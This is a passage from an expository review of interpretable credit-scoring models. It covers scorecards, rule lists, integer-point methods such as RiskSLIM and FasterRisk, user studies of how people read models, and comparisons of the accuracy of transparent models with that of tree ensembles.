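The scaling factor a is arbitrary, and the minus sign means that positive points raise the predicted probability of repayment. The table shows an invented model with a = 20.

| Rule | Weight | Effect on odds of default | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rule | 0.10 | start at 0.111 | +44 |
| Over 0.80 of limit | 0.75 | × 3 | −22 |
| At least one missed payment | 0.60 | × 1.5 | −8 |

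Ana meets both conditions, so her odds of default are 0.111 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.5 and her probability of default is one third. Someone who meets only the condition for high credit use has odds of 0.33 and a 25% risk of default, though the weight of 0.75 is easy to misread as a 75% risk.

Lesnik and Schäfer contrast models that add up points from rules with the "knock-out" rules in many lenders' decision software, where one rule is enough for a rejection. In a model that adds up points, good points from one rule can offset bad points from another, but the reader has to find every rule that applies before they can interpret the total.

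#### Using rules to find what a crisis changed

Lesnik and Schäfer mainly describe a diagnostic use. They trained two XGBoost models on data from Fannie Mae, the US mortgage financier, one on loans from the second quarter of 2006 and the other on loans from the same quarter of 2010. They then scored the 2010 loans with both models and trained a rule model to predict the difference between the two scores. This correction layer has 15 single-condition rules and a base rule. With it added, the 2006 model came close to the 2010 model's AUC and closely matched observed default rates across five credit score bands.

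Borrowers with credit scores below 706 defaulted about 15% more often in 2010 than the 2006 model predicted, even though their default rate had fallen from 6.36% in 2006 to 2.77% in 2010. The default rate alone is misleading because lenders had become much stricter, so the borrowers in that band were better in other respects. The 2006 model, which takes their other recorded characteristics into account, predicted that only 2.4% of the 2010 borrowers would default. The correction layer accounts for the higher actual rate with a rule worth −1.98 points for a score below 706.

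Lesnik and Schäfer treat that rule as the pure decline in these borrowers' creditworthiness, with everything else held constant. That goes too far. The rule holds constant only what the other fifteen rules capture, and several of them overlap or measure something other than the borrower:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Interest rate from 5.25% to under 6% | −2.92 |
| Credit score below 706 | −1.98 |
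| Single-family home | −1.05 |
| Interest rate of 6% or more | −0.97 |
| Combined loans of 80% or more of the home's value | −0.91 |
| Insurance percentage of 9 or more | +1.50 |

The largest penalty is for a middling interest rate. Market rates were well over a percentage point lower in 2010 than in 2006, so a 5.5% mortgage was cheap in 2006 and expensive in 2010. The rule may mostly reflect a change in the kind of borrower who got that rate. If the insurance figure in the last two rows refers to mortgage insurance, which Fannie Mae normally requires on loans above 80% of the home's value, most borrowers who lose 0.91 points for a large loan also gain 1.50. The net gain of 0.59 points would suggest that such loans had become less risky than the old model expected, although the large-loan rule alone suggests the opposite.

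Lesnik and Schäfer recognise that rules almost never apply in isolation, so they recommend examining groups of borrowers who meet the same combination of rules. They compare each group's predicted default rate with the observed one, and split the group further if the two differ. This is a sounder way to use the layer than reading the list from top to bottom. They also suggest adding the layer to a current model to simulate a similar crisis, which assumes that the next crisis would hit the same kinds of borrowers.

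### Learning whole-number points directly

The points in these models are fractions unless someone rounds them, and rounding can seriously distort a model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regression with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three inputs drop out of the model, and the first counts no more than the second or the third. Keeping the fractions would avoid this, but whole-number points make a score easier to use, as Cui, Li and colleagues note in *Learning Interpretable Point-Based Clinical Risk Scores via Direct Optimization* (2026).

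The alternative to rounding is to search for good whole numbers from the start. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin introduced in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), minimises the log-loss plus a penalty for each input used, and allows only small whole-number coefficients. It searches using an approximation of the loss built from straight-line lower bounds, and refines the approximation wherever it is inaccurate. The bounds also limit how much better any other score could be, and when that limit reaches zero, RiskSLIM can certify that it has found the best one.

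FasterRisk is faster but does not provide the certificate. It adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten most promising partial models at each step. It then swaps single inputs to produce a pool of other models that are nearly as good, and rounds each model's coefficients to whole numbers. Before rounding, it multiplies all the coefficients by a common factor, trying about 20 different factors. A factor of 3.4 would turn the six coefficients above into 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps every input and roughly preserves the proportions. FasterRisk also rounds one coefficient at a time, so that later roundings can offset earlier errors. The table that converts totals into risks divides by the same factor, so the user never sees it.

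Liu and colleagues compared RiskSLIM and FasterRisk on six datasets, including one from FICO. On the FICO data, RiskSLIM reached the 15-minute limit for every model with more than one input, while FasterRisk finishes within minutes. FasterRisk also had the higher AUC on all six datasets, by a wide margin on the FICO data, where many inputs are strongly correlated. RiskSLIM's AUC was still lower when it was allowed to run for an hour, partly because it has no multiplier and so has fewer scores to choose from.

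The pool lets a lender pick the card that best fits what it knows about borrowers. It also shows that more than one set of points can be reasonable. Two of FasterRisk's cards for judging breast lesions have five lines each and test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One gives 3 points for being 60 or over. The other gives 1 point for being 45 or over and 3 more for being 60 or over, so a 65-year-old gets 4 points for age, and a reader who looked only at the line for 60 would miss one of those points.

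#### A five-line credit card score

RiskSLIM and FasterRisk both optimise the log-loss, but other objectives are possible. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) trains whole-number scores on a form of AUC. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, optimise the value of the decisions themselves. For a cutoff p,

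net benefit = share of all applicants who are defaulters above the cutoff − (share who are repayers above it) × p / (1 − p)

At a cutoff of 0.20, p / (1 − p) is 0.25. If a lender refuses 1,500 of 10,000 applicants and 500 of them would have defaulted, the net benefit is 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. Chi and Birbil add up the net benefit over cutoffs from 0 to 90%, in steps of ten percentage points, and weight each cutoff equally. A lender that never accepts a risk above 20% could give the high cutoffs no weight.

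They applied the method to Give Me Some Credit, the public data on 150,000 borrowers, and obtained this card for the risk of serious delinquency within two years:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of credit limit used, rounded to one decimal and capped at 1.5 | 10 × share |
| Any previous late payment of 30 days or more | +9 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
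| Aged 52 or over | −2 |

| Total points | Risk |
|---|---|
| up to 9 | 2.8% |
| 10 to 14 | 14.0% |
| 15 to 17 | 26.8% |
| 18 or 19 | 37.1% |
| 20 | 48.9% |
| 21 to 24 | 53.4% |
| 25 or more | 90.0% |

Suppose Ana is 30, has few accounts and no mortgage, and was more than 30 days late with the payment she missed. She gets 9 + 9 = 18 points, which corresponds to a risk of 37.1%. If the lender's cutoff is a 20% risk, it refuses anyone with 15 points or more. Ana can work out in her head that she needs to get her credit use down to 0.5.

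Even on such a short card, the lines overlap slightly. The count of open credit lines and loans includes mortgages, so someone with seven accounts who takes out a first mortgage gains a point on one line and loses it on another. The risk bands are also very wide. About 6.7% of the borrowers became seriously delinquent, so if the risks in the table are right, at least 65% of borrowers must be in the lowest band. The card gives them all the same estimate of 2.8%, so it can't help a lender that wants to offer its safest customers better terms.

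Chi and Birbil then trained a new version on three quarters of the borrowers and tested it on the rest. They used an exact solver for one card and simulated annealing, a faster random search, for another. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between predicted and observed risk.

| Model | Inputs kept | AUC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card from the exact solver | 4 | 0.8413 | 0.0015 |
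| Card from simulated annealing | 2 | 0.8362 | 0.0009 |
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 0.8136 | 0.0121 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 0.8415 | 0.0037 |
| XGBoost | not counted | 0.8388 | 0.0108 |

A scorecard with four inputs performs almost as well as a regression with eight. The comparison with XGBoost is less informative because every model received the same simplified inputs, in which three counts of late payments were merged into one yes/no answer. Poretschkin's scorecards, which kept the counts separate, reached AUCs of about 0.85 on the same public data. Merging the counts therefore probably reduced accuracy, and the potential loss was greatest for XGBoost.

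## What experiments with readers show

Only tests with people can show whether readers use scorecards and short rule lists correctly, even when these look easy to follow. In an early test, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*) asked inexperienced users to solve problems with a decision table (a grid that gives the outcome for each combination of conditions), a tree or written rules. Tables did significantly better on accuracy, response time and users' confidence in their answers, and users also voted them the easiest to use. One likely reason is that a table shows every combination, so the reader doesn't have to remember which earlier rules failed to apply.

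Users also tended to answer more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as the models grew, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that beyond a certain size a model has little practical use. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out that Huysmans and colleagues don't report whether the users knew anything about the subject matter, and unfamiliarity could explain some of the difficulty. The same paper describes a study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models, and the students sometimes found the larger one easier to understand.

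*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes six experiments in which Lage and colleagues asked 900 people in total to work out predictions from rule sets, check predictions and answer counterfactual questions. More complex rule sets took participants longer but didn't make them significantly less accurate. So a validator with a week to read a model can probably handle many more rules than a call-centre worker with an applicant on the phone.

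### Trees and logistic regression on the same task

Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people online to run a model by hand on one case, then say what it would decide after a small change to one input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. Participants saw a tree as a diagram, but for a logistic regression they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add, and how to convert the total into a probability. They answered "yes" if the probability was above 0.5, though checking whether the total was above zero would have given the same answer without the conversion.

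The results fit the common belief that trees and logistic regressions are easier to follow than neural networks. Participants also became slower and less accurate as the number of operations rose, so counting operations gives a rough way to compare rules with coefficients. Ana's path through the invented lender's tree takes three comparisons, while her log-odds take three multiplications and three additions before the comparison with the cutoff. Slack and colleagues count comparisons and arithmetic separately, which seems wise, since most people find it easier to check whether a number exceeds 0.80 than to multiply by it.

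The number of inputs is a poor guide to the number of operations a model needs. One example tree has only two inputs, but one case passes through five levels and takes 17 operations, while another passes through ten levels and takes 32. A logistic regression with two inputs never needs more than two multiplications and a short sum.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing rules with logistic coefficients, but it did not involve credit. The inputs were letters with made-up values, so that nobody could benefit from knowing the subject. The data were simple enough that every model classified the test cases perfectly. A loan officer would know what a missed payment is and might spot an absurd answer, but would also be working with a model that is often wrong.

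### Judging the size of a change

The worksheet spared its users the hardest part of logistic regression, which is to see from a coefficient how much a risk will change. Dervovic and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan, tested this directly. They compared logistic regression with a linearised additive model, which replaces the S-shaped logistic curve with three straight lines:

linearised risk = 0.5 + log-odds / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

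They prove that no other set of three lines comes closer to the curve in squared error. Without retraining the model, the lender can divide each coefficient by 5.2 to convert it from a change in log-odds to a change in risk. In the invented lender's equation, a missed payment adds 0.9 / 5.2 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points, for everyone whose risk stays between the limits.

| Applicant | Logistic risk | After one more missed payment | Linearised risk | After one more missed payment |
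|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |

The main drawback, as Ben's risk of zero shows, is that the linearised model rounds every risk below about 7% down to zero and every risk above about 93% up to certainty. This is a serious problem for a lender that sets interest rates by risk, because many of its good customers may be below 7%. Dervovic and colleagues suggest capping the output slightly short of 0 and 1, or making the middle line less steep, though a less steep line fits the curve less well. The lender would also have to raise its cutoff from 20% to 23%, the linearised risk that corresponds to a logistic risk of 20%. If it left the cutoff at 20%, it would start to refuse people whose logistic risk was only about 17.4%.

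Linearising reduced AUC very little. Across 24 public credit and bankruptcy datasets, the typical loss was 0.000 for logistic regression and 0.003 for each of two more flexible additive models. For logistic regression this is almost inevitable, because the straight lines keep applicants in the same order except where they give several of them the same score of 0 or 1. The zero loss is also weak evidence because thirteen of the datasets came from Lending Club, and on twelve of those the logistic regression had an AUC of at most 0.56, so it had hardly any accuracy to lose. On Australian credit data, where it predicted well, its AUC fell from 0.926 to 0.923.

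Calibration worsened a little more. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew by about 0.005, and the largest by about 0.03. On the Lending Club data, one of the linearised additive models gave more than 80% of borrowers a risk of exactly 0 or 1. Those data include payments and recoveries recorded after the loan, which probably pushed the original model's predictions unusually close to 0 or 1.

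#### The experiment

Dervovic and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm to take part. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training questions and answered enough of the others to be included in the analysis. Each of the six test scenarios showed a logistic model with two inputs next to its linearised version, with both models' coefficients and their outputs for a starting case. Participants then saw one input change and had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. The options for the size of the change were about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or "don't know".

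In one scenario, the second input rose by 1.694. Its coefficient in the linearised model was 0.118, so the output rose by 1.694 × 0.118 = 0.20. In the logistic model the coefficient was 0.614, and the same multiplication gives 1.04, which can't be a change in probability because it is greater than 1. Finding that change requires computing the log-odds before and after the input rises and converting both to probabilities. The probability rises from 0.088 to 0.214, an increase of about 0.13.

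Participants could mostly tell the direction of the change from either model, because they only had to look at the sign of the coefficient. The linearised form still had a small advantage, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points for the difference in success rates. For the size of the change, the interval was 23 to 50 points. Most answers for the linearised models were right, while the most common answer for the logistic models was "don't know", followed by wrong answers.

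The comparison put logistic regression at somewhat of a disadvantage, because nobody told the participants what kind of models they were looking at. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that a study can show people to be biased only if a perfectly rational reader could have found the best answer from the same information. Here, such a reader would have had to recognise the logistic curve from the training examples. The questionnaire also advised participants to rely on intuition rather than spend long on calculations, although it allowed calculators. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coefficients alone explain risk poorly, even to specialists, but weaker evidence about readers who also have the formula or a worksheet like the one Slack and colleagues provided.

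Its questions also covered changes in probability, which matter more for pricing than for a yes-or-no decision. The arithmetic for a yes-or-no decision is the same in both forms.

### When more coefficients make readers worse

Readers can struggle even with linear models, which have no curves to interpret. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, while the other half saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models predicted the same price for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

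In the first experiment, participants who saw two coefficients were the best at predicting the model's output, and those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The result for eight coefficients came from an unplanned analysis, but it appeared again in the next experiment with new participants. It matters for lending because the SAS handbook on scorecards recommends 8 to 15 inputs. However, a scorecard replaces the multiplication with a table of points, so it should be easier to use than eight raw coefficients.

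Being able to predict the model's prices didn't make people use it better. For ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model without its coefficients.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments for which the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The researchers couldn't measure anyone's error on that apartment, because it was invented and had no true price. They could measure errors on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and participants who saw the coefficients made larger ones.

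This probably happened because the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who were then shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms almost eliminated the harm from showing coefficients. A lender whose staff can override a model could use either measure, for instance by asking loan officers to assess an application before they see the score.

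The effect of model size also depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) examined how well people could use explanations of models' predictions to tell which model was more accurate. The number of inputs in the explanation made no detectable difference. A shorter model may help a validator reproduce a decision without helping them much to judge whether the model is good.

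### What readers prefer

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 respondents four of the forms they had derived from their fitted equation: the pruned equation, the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally. The respondents saw all four for both the loan data and the online fraud data. They rated how easy each was to understand and chose the one they would use in practice, without seeing how well any of them predicted.

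Between 92% and 100% of responses correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction, whichever form the respondents read. However, the question was easy because respondents could almost read the answer in the rule. For example, the directional rule for loans predicts default when total interest received is high. Respondents did not have to apply any form to a borrower, which would have been hard with the directional rule because it does not define "high" and "low".

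Preferences differed much more than comprehension. Two of the four forms use points, so random choices would have favoured points half the time.

| Group | Directional rule | Scorecard or tally | Pruned equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Finance or risk background (14 people) | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| AI researchers (20 people) | 18% | 72% | 10% |

The finance group's dislike of points is surprising, since lenders have used scorecards for decades. The group had 14 people, three of whom also did AI research, so the result could easily depend on who happened to reply. Lumadjeng and colleagues call the assessment exploratory and note that it measures stated preferences, not use in real decisions. The AI researchers might also have chosen differently if they had known that the directional rule predicted far better on the loan data than either form that uses points.

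Other experiments give more reason to be careful with stated preferences. Most participants in the JPMorgan study said that neither model was easier to use, although they did far better with the linearised one. Thirteen named the linearised model as easier, and one named the logistic. Dervovic and colleagues conclude that anyone who sends out explanations should be able to confirm to readers that they have understood correctly. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-input model with visible coefficients than in the eight-input black box, but they relied on it no more. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

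People may also prefer a rule for reasons that have little to do with using it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, 390 online workers made 2,958 judgments, mostly about which of two machine-learned rules was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose these topics because participants would understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true. Participants showed no strong preference for short rules, and on some topics they slightly preferred longer ones.

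If the same holds in lending, a refusal that lists four conditions could seem better justified than one that lists two, even when two are enough to guarantee the decision. The unneeded conditions that Izza and colleagues found in decision trees might then make an explanation more convincing but less accurate.

### How readers misread rules

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, draw on psychology experiments to list twenty ways people might misjudge a rule. They say that researchers still need to test these effects on people who read machine-learned rules. Some of the biases clearly apply to lending rules.

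Readers can misread "and" as "or". In an experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, about a quarter of participants took "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to cover everyone in either group. A reader who made the same mistake with rule 2 of the invented lender's list would think the lender refuses everyone with under three years in the job. Kliegr and colleagues suggest wording such as "and also", or a tree diagram that shows the second test following the first. The plausibility experiments avoided the problem by stating that a case must fall into all of the listed groups "simultaneously".

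People also pay too little attention to the number of cases behind a percentage. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. Only 22% of participants correctly chose the small one, where the share varies more from day to day. Readers may trust a 35% default rate among borrowers under a rule equally whether it comes from 20 borrowers or 200. Writing "7 of 20" or "70 of 200" should help, because people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. Counts may also keep readers from mistaking the 35% for the share of all defaulters who meet the rule.

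Another mistake is to average probabilities that should be multiplied. If 80% of applicants meet each of three independent conditions, only 51% meet all three, but people who average would say 80%. Kliegr and colleagues cite experiments by Juslin and colleagues in which people reasoned better about probabilities in logarithmic form, because they could add instead of multiply. Scorecards also let readers add, since their points are rescaled log-odds. If a card includes a table that converts the total into a risk, readers can also skip the step that most of the JPMorgan participants failed at.

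## How much accuracy transparency costs

A lender considering a short scorecard wants to know how many more good borrowers it would refuse, and how many more bad ones it would accept, than with a more complex model. Discussions of this loss of accuracy often mix up three comparisons: rules with logistic regression, either of them with ensembles of trees, and a large transparent model with a small one.

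### Rules against logistic regression

Logistic regression was more accurate than rules in two recent comparisons. Zahvie, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *RASF-LCS*, used an evolutionary method to learn if-then rules from two public sets of loan applications. The rules classified 86.5% of test cases correctly on the first set and 83.4% on the second, against 88.9% and 90.0% for logistic regression. Rejecting every applicant would have been correct for 77.8% of cases in the first set. Compared with that baseline, logistic regression cut errors by half and the rules cut them by about two fifths. The rule-based model was also hard to read as a whole because it had about 6,500 rules. The data record whether a lender approved each loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so they are only indirect evidence about default.

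Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, tested many classifiers on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. The data, released by FICO, have 23 inputs. About half of the borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. With the inputs divided into ranges, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.801, and CART, a greedy tree learner, reached 0.771. Better search helps trees a little. On the same data, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, found an optimised tree with only seven leaves that was about 72% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CART and 73.1% for logistic regression.

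A rule-based method by Dash and colleagues had an accuracy of 71.1% in Chen and colleagues' tests but an AUC of only 0.621. Since about half of the borrowers defaulted, even yes-or-no predictions with that accuracy would have an AUC of about 0.71. The low AUC probably comes from how the researchers turned the rules into a score, which is a reason to be wary of comparing rules with equations on AUC alone.

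### Transparent models against tree ensembles

For a decade, the usual reference point was a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues. It compared 41 classifiers on eight retail credit datasets, and ensembles ranked borrowers best, according to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025). *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) puts the ensembles' advantage at 0.03 to 0.05 AUC.

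Later results range from no advantage to a slightly larger one. The table combines the FICO results with AUCs from three other studies. Schwartz and colleagues used Lending Club loans, Kanziga and colleagues used Taiwanese credit card accounts, and *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) used records of borrowers' behaviour over time.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Another transparent model |
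|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity, raw inputs | 0.771 | 0.782 | |
| FICO home equity, inputs in ranges | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.806 (two-layer additive model) |
| Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.674 (explainable boosting machine) |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.775 | |
| Behaviour over time | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.900 (logistic model with daily data) |

The FICO data support either side, depending on how the analyst prepares the inputs. XGBoost leads by 0.011 AUC on the raw inputs, but the lead vanishes when the inputs are grouped into ranges, as in an ordinary scorecard. Grouping improved XGBoost too, which is odd because trees choose their own cutpoints. If the researchers included the test data when they set the ranges, every AUC for the grouped inputs is a little too high.

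In the last row, more detailed inputs improved accuracy more than a more complex model did. With only month-end data, the new logistic model had an AUC of 0.892, not significantly better than the standard regression, so the gain came mainly from the daily data. A lender that wants more accuracy might do better to look for new inputs before trying a more complex model, although XGBoost could also benefit from those inputs.

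Schwartz and colleagues found that boosted trees beat logistic regression in credit scoring by only 0.003, although they call the advantage well established. They didn't tune their models extensively, so XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. The explainable boosting machine, which beat XGBoost, adds up fitted curves, mostly one for each input, and analysts can plot every curve.

XGBoost is also no longer the strongest competitor. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 classifiers on 14 default datasets. Tabular foundation models, particularly TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. These are neural networks pretrained on large collections of tables, many of them synthetic. The lender supplies data on its past borrowers, their outcomes and the new applicant, and the network returns a probability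 of default without further training. A validator therefore has no fitted equation or trees to read.

### Large transparent models against small ones

Removing inputs from a transparent model can reduce accuracy more than choosing a transparent model over a complex one. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.79 for an additive model with 11 inputs, while Chen and colleagues' model with all 23 reaches 0.806. That difference is larger than the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost in either FICO row of the table.

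On Lending Club, the loss of accuracy was much smaller. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.674 with all 87 inputs and 0.672 with 20, and Schwartz and colleagues saw no substantial improvement beyond 10 inputs. Including as many as nine interactions between pairs of inputs raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.4%.

### Why many good models might include a simple one

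In 2018, Rudin called the idea that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. Her explanation starts from the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many datasets admit very different models that are about equally accurate. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose performance is within some tolerance of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

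*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a formal argument for when a simple model can be nearly as accurate as a complex one. Its main assumption is that every complex model has a simple one close to it, with nearly the same predictions. If so, the Rashomon set (the models nearly as accurate as the best one) contains a simple model whenever it contains a complex model and everything close to it. The assumption is plausible for trees, because a single deeper tree can reproduce any boosted ensemble of trees, and shallower trees can approximate deep ones.

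*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why Rashomon sets should be large in fields such as lending. Two applicants with identical files may have different outcomes because one of them loses her job. Such chance events make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model is more likely to fit accidents in the training data. An analyst who sees it fail on new data will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models come close to the best.

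In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument to noisy outcomes, so it doesn't cover tasks like recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer involves no chance. Her "simple" models include additive models with curves, and optimised trees that fit on a sheet of paper. She considers plain linear models and CART trees too crude for many problems. The argument also doesn't apply to imitating an existing model, because that model's outputs contain no noise. This is consistent with the fidelity lost when Lumadjeng and colleagues rewrote one equation as rules.

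Rudin's favourite example comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. In a 2001 reply to Breiman, Hoadley reported that he had tried many ways of adding interactions to a large scorecard and that none improved its test results. The scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Hoadley also found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well. This is good evidence that a black box is unnecessary, but even a scorecard with 27 characteristics is much longer than the ones people in the experiments could use.

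The theory also does not determine how much accuracy is lost within the tolerance. With 10,000 borrowers, a measured accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so models that differ by half a point are hard to tell apart. With a million borrowers, the standard error falls to 0.045 points, which makes the same difference easy to detect. More data also make overfitting less likely, so the analyst has less reason to simplify. The argument is therefore most convincing for small and medium-sized lenders.

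### The two-layer model in the FICO challenge

FICO released the home-equity data for a 2018 competition, which asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Chen and colleagues submitted a transparent model instead and won the FICO Recognition Award.

Their two-layer additive risk model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, called subscales, such as delinquency or the length of the credit history. Each subscale is a small scorecard that produces its own probability of default, and a second logistic regression combines the ten probabilities:

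subscale risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(intercept + points for the inputs in the subscale))

final risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(intercept + sum of weight × subscale risk))

The points come from one-sided conditions. For an outside risk estimate, where higher is safer, every applicant with a recorded value starts at −1.094 points. The applicant then gets 0.782 points if the value is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. A value of 33 meets every condition, for a total of 1.799. The points for these four conditions and the weights on the subscales can't be negative, so a worse value can never lower the final risk.

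The two-layer model had the highest AUC in the comparison, 0.806, but its lead over logistic regression and XGBoost on the same binned inputs wasn't statistically significant. A single scorecard with the same constraints reached 0.805, so the second layer adds almost nothing to accuracy. The two-layer structure does give a loan officer a separate risk for each topic, but the reader must interpret eleven logistic curves, and most participants in the JPMorgan experiment struggled to judge changes along one.

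Equally accurate models can also rely on very different facts. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one FICO input at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss by 23% for logistic regression and by 3% for boosted trees, but had no noticeable effect on the two-layer model. A refused applicant might be given a different reason depending on the model, and, as Vidal and Ferry point out, accuracy alone can't justify the choice between such models.

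### What a small gain is worth

Large lenders have a strong reason to care about small differences in accuracy. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 5% would default. It earns £400 on each repaid loan, loses £5,000 on each default, and accepts the 80% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk. It is considering switching from a model with an AUC of 0.80 to one with an AUC of 0.81.

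AUC alone doesn't determine how many defaulters get through, so the calculation needs an assumption about the scores. The usual one is that the scores of defaulters and repayers both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the averages of the two groups are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a d of 1.19, and an AUC of 0.81 to 1.24. The lender can use the better model to reduce defaults or to approve more people.

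| | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.81, same number of loans | AUC 0.81, same default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 80,000 | 80,000 | 81,834 |
| Defaults | 1,969 | 1,878 | 2,014 |
| Default rate | 2.46% | 2.35% | 2.46% |
| Profit | £21.37 million | £21.86 million | £21.86 million |

Either way, the better model is worth about £490,000, or £6 a loan. A lender with ten million applicants would gain £49 million. Applicants also benefit, because in the second column 91 people who would repay get loans that would otherwise have gone to defaulters.

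A gap as large as the one on the Taiwanese data would matter to almost any lender. By the same method, with the 22.1% default rate in those data and a 70% approval rate, raising the AUC from 0.719 to 0.775 would reduce defaults by about 1,600 per 100,000 applicants, from roughly 10,200.

These sums assume that all loans are the same size and that the gain in AUC applies near the cutoff. A model could instead gain 0.01 by ranking very safe borrowers more accurately, which would change no decisions. The lender would also have to subtract the extra cost of building, validating and explaining the more complex model, and at a small firm that cost could easily exceed £490,000.

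A bank may also be able to hold less capital if supervisors let it use its own models to calculate the requirement. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Alonso and Carbó, who estimate that machine learning could save 12.4% to 17% of that capital. This estimate can't be used to calculate the saving from a particular AUC difference, because capital depends on the predicted probabilities of default and the mix of loans, not just on how the model ranks borrowers.

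### The case for complex models

Short models also leave out interactions between inputs, and this may matter more than results on public datasets suggest. The public datasets Koklev uses have between 8 and 64 inputs, while a large bank may have years of transactions for each customer. Such a bank can therefore infer fairly little about its own data from the weak effect of interactions in the Lending Club data.

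Tabular foundation models challenge Rudin's argument more directly. Baesens and colleagues found that these models' largest gains came with small samples and very rare defaults, where the risk of overfitting should favour a simple model. But these networks don't have to learn everything from the lender's few defaults, because they have already learned general patterns in earlier training. Noise in the lender's data limits how well any model can predict, but a simple model fitted to those data alone may not reach that limit.

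Complex models can also meet some of the demands that lead people to prefer simple ones. Koklev constrained boosted trees so that their predictions move in the expected direction, for example so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. This typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2% on large datasets, but by 2% to 3% on small datasets with many constrained inputs. The constraints prevent some embarrassing results, but nobody can read the constrained ensemble as a scorecard.

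### What would change each side's mind

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she accepted that one might exist. In lending, a good counterexample would be a black box that kept a valuable accuracy advantage on new borrowers after skilled analysts had tried modern interpretable methods and improved the inputs. But a defender of interpretable models could always blame the remaining gap on too little effort, or keep calling larger models interpretable until the gap closed. A fair test would need to set the maximum size of the transparent model and the smallest gap that counts in advance.

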